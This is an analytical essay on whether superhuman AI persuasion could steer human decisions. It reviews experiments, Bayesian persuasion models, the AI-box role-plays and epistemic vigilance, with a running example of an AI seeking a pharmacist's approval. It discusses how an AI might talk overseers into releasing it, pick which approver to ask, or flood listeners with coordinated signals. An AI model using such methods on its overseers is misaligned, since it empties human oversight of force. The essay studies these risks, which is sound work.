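# Whether superhuman AI persuasion could make human choices foregone conclusions

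## What it would mean for a choice to be a foregone conclusion

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. It became a practical matter in the early 2020s with chatbots, which can converse with millions of people at once and answer their objections. Political scientists study it because campaigns may use it on voters. AI safety researchers also study it, because many plans for keeping powerful AI under control give a human the final decision, which offers little protection if the AI can reliably persuade that human.

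Suppose a hospital's chief pharmacist must approve or refuse a proposal to let an AI system order drugs without a human check. The system can write to her, and its goal is to get her approval. Nobody threatens or bribes her, and she is free to refuse. Her freedom to refuse might still not affect the outcome, because a capable enough system could perhaps get a yes from her nearly every time. Anyone who knew the system's goal could then predict her answer. The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* states the broadest form of this fear, that once a superintelligence (an AI far beyond any human in ability) exists, any choice humanity faces "will be predetermined".

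### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats influence as the widest category, which includes coercion and persuasion. Coercion is influence through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of injury. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The paper divides persuasion by method into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making.

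Showing the pharmacist an accurate table of the system's past ordering errors would be rational persuasion. Showing a doctored table would be manipulation, and so would timing a message for the end of a double shift because tired people agree more easily. Threatening to publish the pharmacist's medical records would be coercion. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that real cases are often mixed. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session.

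Coercion can already succeed with near certainty. The coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable option, and the victim, who can still decide, rationally takes it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives potentially more certain results as one reason coercion can appeal to those who use it. Achieving the same certainty through communication alone, without force or payment, would be new.

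Rational persuasion works only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, a condition that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes in its definition. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes reasons that people can inspect and reject. So if the ordering system has a bad record, an honest account of it should lead a competent pharmacist to refuse, even if the persuader wants her to approve. This limits the persuader less than it seems to, because the persuader may choose which true facts she sees.

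"Irresistible persuasion" need not be a contradiction, even if persuasion is by definition something a person can resist. The pharmacist may still be able to refuse even though hardly anyone in her position ever does, and the fear is about how rarely people would refuse.

### Influencing, predicting and steering

Suppose that, as far as an ordinary observer can tell, the pharmacist is 60% likely to approve the proposal. If a thousand similar pharmacists at different hospitals received the same proposal, about 600 would approve it and 400 would refuse. Three outsiders then enter the scenario, one at a time.

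Suppose 1,000 hospitals are each deciding whether to approve a proposal, and each is 60% likely to approve it. If a persuader sends them good letters in favor, the likelihood rises to 70% and 100 more hospitals approve. Equally strong letters against the proposal would instead raise refusals from 400 to 500.

A forecaster has read everything that each pharmacist ever wrote and can name the answer in advance with 99% accuracy, but has no contact with any of them. The forecaster is right about some 990 hospitals. Still, 600 approve and 400 refuse, exactly as they would have done if the forecaster had never been born. (The 60% and the 99% do not conflict. The 60% describes what an ordinary observer can tell, and the forecaster knows more.)

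A steerer gets approval from 990 hospitals when approval is the aim, and refusal from 990 when refusal is the aim.

| Who is involved | Approvals per 1,000 if the aim is approval | Approvals per 1,000 if the aim is refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | 700 | 500 | 200 |
| Forecaster | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Steerer | 990 | 10 | 980 |

The last column matters most because it shows how far the outcome depends on the outsider's aim. It is calculated as P(approve | aim is approval) − P(approve | aim is refusal). Only the steerer makes the choice a foregone conclusion. The forecaster scores zero despite near-perfect knowledge, and a lobbyist who collects 990 approvals for a proposal that 990 pharmacists liked anyway would also score zero.

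Worries about superintelligence tend to run prediction and steering together. The forum post does so when it moves from an AI that can predict you better than you can yourself to one that can bring about whatever outcome it wants. A reply beneath it pulls them apart: an AI might predict exactly what a human will decide and still not act to bring about the outcome it prefers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a related point about freedom. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, holds that causation and control are different things, and that the free will worth wanting does not require a person to be absolutely unpredictable. (Whether a person whom someone else steers is still free is a harder matter.)

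A forecast that reaches the people it is about can change what they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey research on such forecasts in *Performative Prediction*. They take from the economists Grunberg and Modigliani a distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter events. A public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

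A made-up example shows why this falls short of steering. Suppose the percentage of hospitals that approve is 30 plus half of whatever percentage the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 60%, then 60% approve and the forecast is correct, but if the forecaster announces 90%, only 75% approve. By announcing anything from 0% to 100%, the forecaster can push approvals to any level between 30% and 80%. That is a lot of influence, but the forecaster can't push approvals to 1% or 99%, and 60% is the only forecast that would be correct.

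Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that a company with a predictive model has two ways to predict well. It can learn what people are like, or it can steer them towards behaviour that its model predicts more easily. *Performative Power* (2022) extends this distinction to any goal a firm may have. In this literature, "steering" covers any such push, however slight, but steering a choice in the strong sense means being able to bring about whichever answer one picks.

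A system that can predict people's choices can nearly settle an organization's decision without changing anyone's mind, if it can choose whom to ask. Suppose any one of a hospital's five pharmacists can sign off on a request, they decide independently, and each is 60% likely to approve. The chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A system that predicts their decisions with 99% accuracy and asks a pharmacist it expects to approve will get the signature about 98% of the time.

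### A test

Given these distinctions, a choice could be called a foregone conclusion if a persuader would almost always succeed in leading many different people to whichever of many outcomes it chose, even though those people hear rival messages and have time to reflect.

"Almost every time" is vague, and 99% is only a convenient figure. How much the difference between 90% and 99% matters depends on the rules of the decision. If ten people must all consent, and each decides independently, a persuader with a 99% chance of convincing each person has about a 90% chance of convincing all ten. With a 90% chance per person, that falls to 35%. Rules can also favour the persuader. If the system may ask the same pharmacist every week, and each request has an independent 10% chance of success, it has a 65% chance of at least one yes within ten weeks. Real answers are seldom independent, so these figures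 are rough, but they suggest that the decision procedure can matter as much as the persuader's skill.

The requirement that a persuader be able to reach many targets rules out the lobbyist with the popular proposal. Someone who could as easily get a competent pharmacist to refuse a proposal as to approve it cannot be relying on the strength of the evidence alone, since the same evidence does not favour both answers. Such a persuader must be selecting what she sees or bypassing her reasoning. The persuader need not be able to reach every target, though. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could be extremely persuasive without being able to convince people that 1+1=3, and that it probably would not need to.

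The test should include rival messages and time because a persuader controls only some of the inputs to a decision. Another forum post, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, models a person as a function f(a, b, c, …) that turns inputs into actions. Suppose a is the message, and b and c are everything else, such as a colleague's warning or a night's sleep. Some combination of inputs may well produce approval, but that does not mean any single message would produce it regardless of the other inputs. A system that can get the pharmacist's approval only while she hears from nobody else is less persuasive than one that can get it regardless, and a hospital can guard against it by making her wait and consult others.

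### Levels of persuasive ability

Much of the debate uses the word "superhuman", which is easy to confuse with "irresistible". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, lays out four admittedly crude levels:

- **Median human:** an ordinary person.
- **Median professional:** a typical salesperson making sales, or a typical diplomat in a negotiation.
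- **Peak human:** the best people at a particular kind of persuasion, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in political talk face to face.
- **Superhuman:** meaningfully better than the peak in several important dimensions.

In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch explains that the top level requires neither hypnosis nor impossibly good arguments. Linch places mid-2026 systems between professional and peak human level in laboratory conversations, and lower outside the laboratory, but expects them to pass the human peak soon.

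Other sources use different thresholds for superhuman persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls frontier AI "superhuman at persuasion" on paper, citing among other results that it led elite debaters and professional canvassers by about 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an early policy for grading the dangers of the company's models, set a much higher threshold. Its top grade for persuasion, "critical", was for a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI labelled a superhuman threat. This is close to the test above, but it leaves out rival messages and delay. OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion specifically in April 2025, when its recent models had reached "medium", as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*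 (2025). On OpenAI's scale, "medium" meant roughly as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece.

A persuader can be superhuman, meaning better than any human persuader, without being irresistible to the people it talks to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. None of the 275 humans in the two main studies had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans. The AI's lead was large, but about half of the opponents still did not come to support the policy.

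### How experiments measure persuasion

In those debater experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. People's ratings shift a little when they answer the same question twice, so the effect is the difference between the persuaded group's and the control group's final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. The effect was 13.9 points for AI and 8.3 points for the elite debaters.

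Researchers often call these scale points "percentage points", and the phrase invites a misreading. An average rise of 14 points does not mean that 14 people in every hundred changed sides. Imagine three groups of a hundred people, with 50 as the dividing line between opposing and supporting:

- Everyone moves from 20 to 34. The average rises by 14 points and nobody changes sides.
- Twenty people move from 15 to 85, and the other eighty stay where they were. The average rises by 14 points and twenty people change sides.
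- Everyone moves from 45 to 59. The average rises by 14 points and all hundred change sides.

For someone who must say yes or no, the share who cross the line is usually the more informative number.

Other studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread, to compare results from scales of different lengths. The larger of two studies in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations on support for a petition. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size raises the average person from the middle of the control group to about its 56th percentile.

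The same conversations raised the share of people who actually signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 21% signed without the persuasive conversation and about 40% signed with it. If the AI dissuaded nobody from signing, it persuaded roughly a quarter of those who would not otherwise have signed.

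So a small change in opinion accompanied a large change in action, and the petition studies suggest that changes in opinion generally don't predict changes in action. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. The pharmacist's approval is an act, so an experiment that records only her opinion of the proposal could overestimate or underestimate the effect on whether she approves it.

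How much persuasion affects a choice also depends on how soon the person makes it. In a follow-up to the debater experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the participants who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points on the scale to 1.9. Nearly all of the effect would still have been present if they had signed something immediately, but very little would have remained for a decision the following year.

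These designs measure influence much better than they measure steering. In the debater experiments, every persuader argued for policy stances that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well, so the results concern favourable targets. Measuring steering directly would require an experiment that assigns targets at random, so that some persuaders try to get people to approve a proposal and others try to get them to refuse it, and then counts how many people in each group end up on the assigned side.

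## The case that capable AI could steer people reliably

The idea that an AI could talk its way past a human guard predates these experiments. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began the AI-box experiments, a series of role-plays in which he played an AI confined to a computer and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. Some gatekeepers let him out, although they had expected to refuse. Yudkowsky concluded that a human gatekeeper could not be relied on to contain a superintelligence, since a human had already persuaded some to release him. The evidence is thin because there were only a handful of games, Yudkowsky lost some of them, and he kept the transcripts private.

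The AI researcher Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, mentions the games as one hint of what very persuasive people can do, but cautions that the techniques may depend on details of the set-up. Her standard for "highly competent persuasion" is an imagined trial in which a person talks with an AI avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it can fake photographs and videos and may be trying to manipulate them. The AI passes if people have about an even chance of coming away trusting it more than their other sources of information, at least for the next few days.

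Barnes gave a 15% probability that this would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated work, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% to each of two milder possibilities, in which an AI companion or assistant takes months to gain influence, and called all these numbers "very made-up". A success rate of one in two is far below the near certainty needed to make a choice a foregone conclusion. But Barnes points out that a persuader need not change a belief for good in one sitting, as long as the person trusts the AI above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off.

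Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more confident about the order of events. In an October 2023 post, which Tadepalli reproduces, he predicted that AI would out-persuade humans "well before" it surpassed them in general intelligence. He gave no argument for this in the post.

Linch does give arguments, and considers superhuman persuasion reasonably likely in the near future. In the same essay, however, Linch writes that it came to seem somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated AI research, which is a step away from Altman's ordering. This change followed a November 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on how far AI was speeding up AI research. Linch's earlier article raises a more basic doubt. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security,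 and puts more weight on how little the world seems to have changed than on the laboratory results.

### Is there a human ceiling?

The broadest argument that AI could become superhuman at persuasion is based on its record at other skills. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from MIRI, observes that once people automate a computational task, machines usually come to do it far better than humans. In about a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If persuasion is also such a task, and nobody has found a reason why the best human persuaders should be the limit, AI will probably surpass them too.

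It does seem possible to persuade better than skilled humans do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But being more skilled than every human doesn't always mean winning. Extra skill keeps helping almost without limit in Go, whereas it soon stops helping in noughts and crosses. No machine will ever beat a careful human at that game, because careful play always ends in a draw. Which game persuasion resembles depends on the listener as well as the persuader, and the listener, unlike a Go player, can walk away without losing. So the argument gives good reason to expect AI that persuades better than any human, but much less reason to expect AI that nobody can refuse.

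### Rehearsing on a model of the listener

A second argument explains how an AI might get so good. It has three premises:

1. A capable system can predict, at least roughly, how a particular person will respond to a particular message.
2. It can write thousands of candidate messages and compare their predicted effects before it sends any of them.
3. The best of many candidates usually works better than the first one that comes to mind.

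A system that does this would have an advantage over a human persuader, who can rehearse only a few lines and must judge them by intuition. In a conversation, the system could also search again after each reply, using what it had learned about the person.

Suppose that possible messages to the hospital pharmacist differ in how much they raise her chance of approving the proposal, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the system predicted these effects perfectly, the message it picked from 100 would beat an average message by about 12.5 points. Picking from 10,000 would raise the gain to about 19 points, and picking from a million to about 24. If the predictions correlated only 0.5 with the real effects, these gains would halve.

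These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. Doubling the model's accuracy doubles the gain, while ten thousand times as much rehearsal does not quite double it. The argument therefore rests mostly on the first premise. A good model of the pharmacist has to cover her reaction to a message today and the colleague who will warn her tomorrow. It also has to predict the behavior the system wants to change. In the petition studies, a message's effect on people's opinions barely predicted its effect on whether they signed, so a system that rehearsed for agreement could pick the wrong message for getting a signature.

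A model could get better at persuasion by practicing on real people. Many copies can hold conversations at once, and what each learns can go into training the next version. Barnes estimates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. A canvasser who had 20 conversations a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would have 200,000, so the system would get about 150 careers' worth of experience.

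Barnes considers persuasion well suited to machine learning because each attempt is short and feedback is plentiful. She also considers this feedback imperfect, because the views people report straight after a conversation may not be the ones they hold, and may not last or affect what they do. Follow-up surveys and records of later behaviour would give a better signal, but more slowly.

### The argument from historical leaders

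Some people have risen from obscurity to enormous power largely by persuading others. An AI that matched whatever skill they had could do the same, without any technique unknown to humans. Linch pictures superhuman persuasion in this way, as an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, or than Muhammad at building a religious movement.

Adolf Hitler is a common example of a powerful persuader. In 1919 he joined a party with a few dozen members, and by 1933 he ruled Germany. Yet the Nazi party's best result in a free national election was about 37% of the vote, in July 1932. Hitler became chancellor because President Hindenburg appointed him after conservative politicians made a deal. Most voters had resisted years of his persuasion, but he came to rule them anyway.

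Leaders like this show that a persuader can gain great power while failing to persuade most people. They also had help from circumstances, such as an economic depression, and many equally ambitious people failed. A defender of the argument can reply that an AI would not have to rely on one leader's career. It could support many movements at once, wait years for a crisis, and put its effort into whichever ones caught on. Luck would then matter less, but the AI's advantage would come from patience and resources as much as from persuasive skill.

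### Why a modest edge might be enough

This leads to a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Humans could perhaps lose control to a persuasive AI even if no single person's choice was ever close to certain.

If 1,001 people vote independently on a proposal, each with a 50% chance of voting yes, the chance of a yes majority is also 50%. Now suppose a persuader raises each person's chance of voting yes to 55%. Each vote is still hard to predict, but the chance of a yes majority rises to about 99.9%, which makes the outcome practically a foregone conclusion.

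The example makes two assumptions that favor the persuader. The first is an evenly divided electorate, where a modest push can decide the result. If each person started with a 40% chance of voting yes, the same push would raise that to 45%, and the proposal would still lose more than 999 times in 1,000. The second is that people vote independently. Real voters respond to the same news and to each other, so one scandal could outweigh the push.

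Small advantages can also build up when each success makes the next one easier. Suppose two rivals have 20 units of influence each and compete for one unit at a time until one of them has everything. A rival with a 52% chance of winning each round ends up with everything 83% of the time, and one with a 55% chance does so 98% of the time.

A persuader can also sometimes steer a group just by changing what its members expect of each other. One of Linch's examples is a coup. A general who would never act alone may join if he believes all the other generals support it, and if enough of them come to believe this, it becomes true.

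Linch thinks that superhuman persuasion is key to many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. Linch also thinks that even AI that persuades only as well as the best humans could do catastrophic harm without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs that make people worse at managing advanced AI, or by fixing preferences that people would have given up after better reflection. Barnes was less worried. In 2021 she guessed that persuasion, as a separate problem, was perhaps a tenth as large as the more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

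### Honest persuasion as a lower bound

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to convince them that it is good for them, and that the easiest way to convince them is for it to be true. An AI could be much better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself or its operator, and could then present true evidence of the benefit. Honest persuasion therefore sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, whatever lies and manipulation might add. Binder expects that even this lower bound would be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent AI.

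Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps a small margin. Everybody trades willingly. Someone who knows what many people want can do the same with favours, arranging exchanges that those people would not have found by themselves.

Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in 1953. The post had little formal power, and his two predecessors had lost their seats. Senators received committee seats largely by seniority, so many sat on committees that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, persuaded senators to swap, and gained influence over those he had helped. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a particular way. Many senators dealt with him even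 though they disliked or distrusted him.

The Senate then had 96 members, which makes 4,560 pairs who might trade. A million people make about 500 billion pairs. No human could search that many pairs for good trades, but an AI might.

This could be dangerous even if nobody is deceived. Each person may gain from their own deal and still wish that the AI were not becoming so powerful. Someone who refuses gives up the deal's whole benefit but barely slows the AI down, because everyone else keeps trading. Competition between AIs might help, since they would have to offer better terms, and people could use their own AIs to compare offers. Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because an AI that finds better trades earns money and influence, which it can use to find still better ones.

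Part of what Johnson did falls outside persuasion as defined here, because a committee seat in return for a vote is a kind of payment. The honest part works only for outcomes that really are good for the listener, which rules out approval of an ordering system with a bad record. Binder's argument suggests that an AI could get people to do a great many things, but not that it could get them to do any given thing.

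An AI's honest help may make people more likely to go along with a dishonest request later. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, people will usually benefit from trusting what a capable AI tells them, so a salesman with a pitch is the wrong comparison. The main question is whether they will notice when something is off. A pharmacist who has seen the system give good advice a thousand times has a sensible reason to believe it the next time.

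### How far evidence can move an ideal reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents economists' standard model of persuasion through control of the evidence. It shows exactly how much a persuader can achieve if the listener is a perfect reasoner, or Bayesian, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. At the start, both think it is 30% likely. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must then report the results in full. The judge knows that he designed the investigation to get a conviction.

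With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. Take 100 such defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, and she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants although she knows that 70 are innocent.

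No investigation can lead to more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts a group of defendants with the same result only if at least half of them are guilty. Only 30 defendants are guilty, so such groups can include at most 60 people in total.

In general, a Bayesian's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her belief before it. Here the judge ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to her original 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%). An investigation only sorts defendants into groups, without changing how many are guilty. If the judge expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

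If the judge starts with a belief p that the defendant is guilty and convicts at a threshold t, the prosecutor can get a conviction with a probability of at most p/t, or 1 if p is already above t. If she starts at 30% and convicts only at 90%, he can win at most one case in three (0.3/0.9). Lying would not help him, because an ideal reasoner allows for the possibility of lies. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader does at least as well in their model as in any other form of communication with the same listener, including forms that allow lying.

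The same reasoning shows how far a persuader could steer the judge in either direction. The table covers the case where her threshold is still 50%, the persuader fully controls the evidence, and she does what the persuader wants at exactly 50%.

| Judge's initial belief in guilt | Convictions per 100 if the aim is conviction | Convictions per 100 if the aim is acquittal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
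| 10% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 49% | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 70% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 20 |

A perfect reasoner is very easy to steer when she is nearly undecided, because the slightest evidence tips her, but hard to steer when she has a firm opinion, even for someone who controls everything she learns. The figures are the best any persuader could achieve, superintelligent or not, and they would be lower if a defence lawyer could also present her own evidence to the judge.

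### Imperfect reasoners and changeable wants

Experiments have found that people often mistake related sources for independent ones. For example, a reader might see the same anonymous tip in three newspapers and count it as three confirmations. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a persuader who can send unlimited signals can make a listener who always treats those signals as independent believe anything.

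In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor has one very weak test, which gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for 92% of innocent ones. That result should raise the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt only from 30% to about 32%. But if ten witnesses each report it, and she takes their reports for ten separate pieces of evidence, her belief rises to 50% and she convicts. Nobody has lied about the result, and her only mistake is counting it ten times. The prosecutor gets about 94 convictions in 100 cases this way. With two witnesses and a suitably stronger test, he gets about 76, and with a hundred witnesses and a weaker test, more than 99.

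Levy and colleagues go further and consider a persuader who wants the listener to believe the opposite of the truth, whatever the truth is. The two possible answers start out equally likely, and the persuader succeeds if the listener ends up at least two-thirds confident in the wrong one. With a single signal, the persuader succeeds a third of the time. With three coordinated signals the rate is a half, with ten it is two-thirds, and it approaches 100% as the number grows. Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, in which the listener never suspects that the signals are connected and the persuader can coordinate as many as needed. An AI that could write in a thousand voices would find it easier to coordinate many signals than any human propagandist would, but the listener might well become suspicious long before it had used them all.

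Bad reasoning does not always help the persuader. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a wide range of mistakes that people make with probabilities. The listeners they consider range from a gullible one who adopts any belief that someone suggests to a stubborn one who never changes her mind. They find that, for a large class of mistakes, no way of reasoning, including perfect reasoning, is easier or harder to exploit than another in every situation. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) identifies conditions under which revealing the evidence bit by bit, as a chatbot could in a long conversation, benefits the persuader and others under which it backfires.

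People are irrational, but that does not by itself show that a persuader can get whatever answer it wants. The persuader would have to know which mistakes a particular listener makes, and that depends on how well an AI can model a person.

A persuader may also change what the listener wants. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) distinguishes three ways to influence behaviour: changing people's incentives, making an action easier, and giving them information. Its model of a prosecutor persuading a judge covers only information and holds the judge's values fixed. The judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, because she considers convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one equally bad. If the prosecutor could convince her that freeing a guilty person is two and a third times as bad, her threshold would fall to 30%. Since 30% of defendants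 in the example are guilty, she would then convict all of them without seeing any evidence.

Linch's idea of persuasion explicitly includes such changes to people's preferences, emotions, sense of identity and attention. The rule about averages does not limit these changes, because values are not estimates of a fact and need not average out to anything. The rule therefore does not prove that persuasion must fall short. Whether an AI could shift a judge's values that far is a psychological question that the model does not cover.

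### The objection from evolution

Humans have had to persuade each other, and resist persuasion, for as long as they have had language. Someone who could talk others into sharing food or following them had an advantage, and so did someone who could not be fooled. Skill at Go or higher mathematics gave no similar advantage. On this view, natural selection has already removed the easy ways to manipulate people and brought the best human persuaders close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

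Barnes takes this objection seriously and expects few easy gains in persuasion. She adds that people have tried to develop extreme forms of manipulation without much success. One attempt was MKUltra, a secret CIA mind-control research programme that began in the 1950s, though her impression is that the CIA did not run it very carefully.

The objection is stronger as a claim about listeners than about persuaders. Natural selection favoured fast runners too, but horses are still faster than people because selection can only work with the bodies and brains that it has. No human brain could compare a thousand drafts of a sentence or learn from 30 million conversations. But listeners' defences don't have to be perfect to be effective, because they only have to make manipulation unreliable.

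Those defences evolved against human persuaders, however, and they may have gaps that no human could find or use. Barnes notes that brain damage can leave people with unshakable false beliefs, such as that impostors have replaced their family. Reports of delusions among chatbot users also suggest that people can hold on to a belief despite overwhelming evidence. But to get a particular answer, a persuader has to produce a particular belief, which Barnes considers much harder than setting off one of these natural delusions. She suggests that beliefs about whom to trust may be easier to manipulate, which may help to explain cults.

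Barnes concludes from evolution only that people should be hard to talk into important changes in their behavior during a short conversation with someone they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and other persuaders have been limited because they cannot spend as much time with everyone as a friend or partner would.

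## The case that people check what they are told

If evolution made people hard to manipulate, they must have some way of deciding which messages to believe. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have several mental checks for judging whether a message and its source deserve belief, which they collectively call "epistemic vigilance". The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on that paper, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. On that view, an AI that tried to bring about whatever choice it liked would meet the same resistance that has frustrated most human propagandists.

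### Why listeners need protection

A listener wants information that is true and useful. A speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, and the truth may or may not be the best way to get it. From this difference, Sperber and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. People's interests overlap but rarely match exactly, so speakers can often gain by misleading others.
2. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them until listening did more harm than good.
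3. Listeners would then do better to stop listening, and speakers would have no reason to go on talking.
4. In fact people have gone on talking and listening, and they depend on it far more than other animals do.
5. So listeners must be able to judge well enough whom and what to believe.

Mercier, whom strategy+business' *The evolution of trust* quotes, thinks that general gullibility would lead to "the prompt collapse of human communication and cooperation".

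How much protection listeners need depends on how common falsehoods are. Suppose a listener gains 1 unit from believing a true message and loses 3 units from believing a false one. Someone who believes everything gains from listening only if fewer than a quarter of messages are false. Someone who spots half of the false ones gains as long as fewer than 40% are false. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about averages across the kinds of speakers that human ancestors met, but it doesn't settle whether a particular person will resist a particular message.

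People can also be vigilant while trusting others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust each other not to collide, and they can do so safely because each of them watches the others, mostly without noticing, and pays more attention when somebody nearby moves oddly. A pharmacist who approves a hundred routine requests without deliberating may be vigilant in the same way, as long as she would notice something odd in the next one.

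### What people check

Suppose the drug-ordering system writes to the pharmacist that it makes fewer mistakes than her staff. To understand the sentence, she has to recall some of what she knows about the system and the staff, and anything that conflicts with the claim comes to mind at the same time. Sperber and colleagues think that comparing a claim with existing beliefs therefore takes little effort. The comparison is also narrow because she uses only the few beliefs she needed to understand the message.

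If she remembers three bad orders from last month, her response depends on how much she trusts the source and how sure she is of her own belief. If she thinks little of the source, she can simply reject the claim. If she respects the source and holds her belief loosely, she can revise the belief. If she is confident of both, she has to give up her confidence in one, and she will probably have to stop and think about which.

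A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons, which the listener then weighs. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara believes their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy doubts it. Barbara says only that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can then work out the conclusion himself instead of taking her word for it. Mercier and Sperber think human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanges like this one, to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others produce. That would explain why people look mostly for reasons on their own side but are more careful with other people's reasons.

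People who weigh arguments should be open to good ones as well as resistant to bad ones. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier cites dozens and perhaps hundreds of experiments in which good arguments nearly always moved people in the expected direction, though often less far than the persuader would have liked. A persuader with plenty of true facts to choose from can therefore exploit people's habit of weighing arguments.

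The remaining checks concern the source. An informant is reliable only if she knows the truth and means to share it, and both her competence and her goodwill can vary with the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues imagine a woman called Joan, who is reliable about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Assessing every speaker afresh on each subject takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very fast. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces and asked how trustworthy each person looked. Judgements after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness almost at once, though the signs they use may be unreliable.

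### Experiments with children and adults

Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, used puppets to study how children aged three to five judge goodwill. In one study, the experimenter called a puppet kind or mean, and even three-year-olds tended to prefer what a kind puppet told them. In another, the experimenter said that a puppet always lied. Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, whereas children of four and over worked out that the opposite was true. In the last study, a mean puppet did not want the child to find a sweet. Children began to recognize its lies at about four and kept improving until about six.

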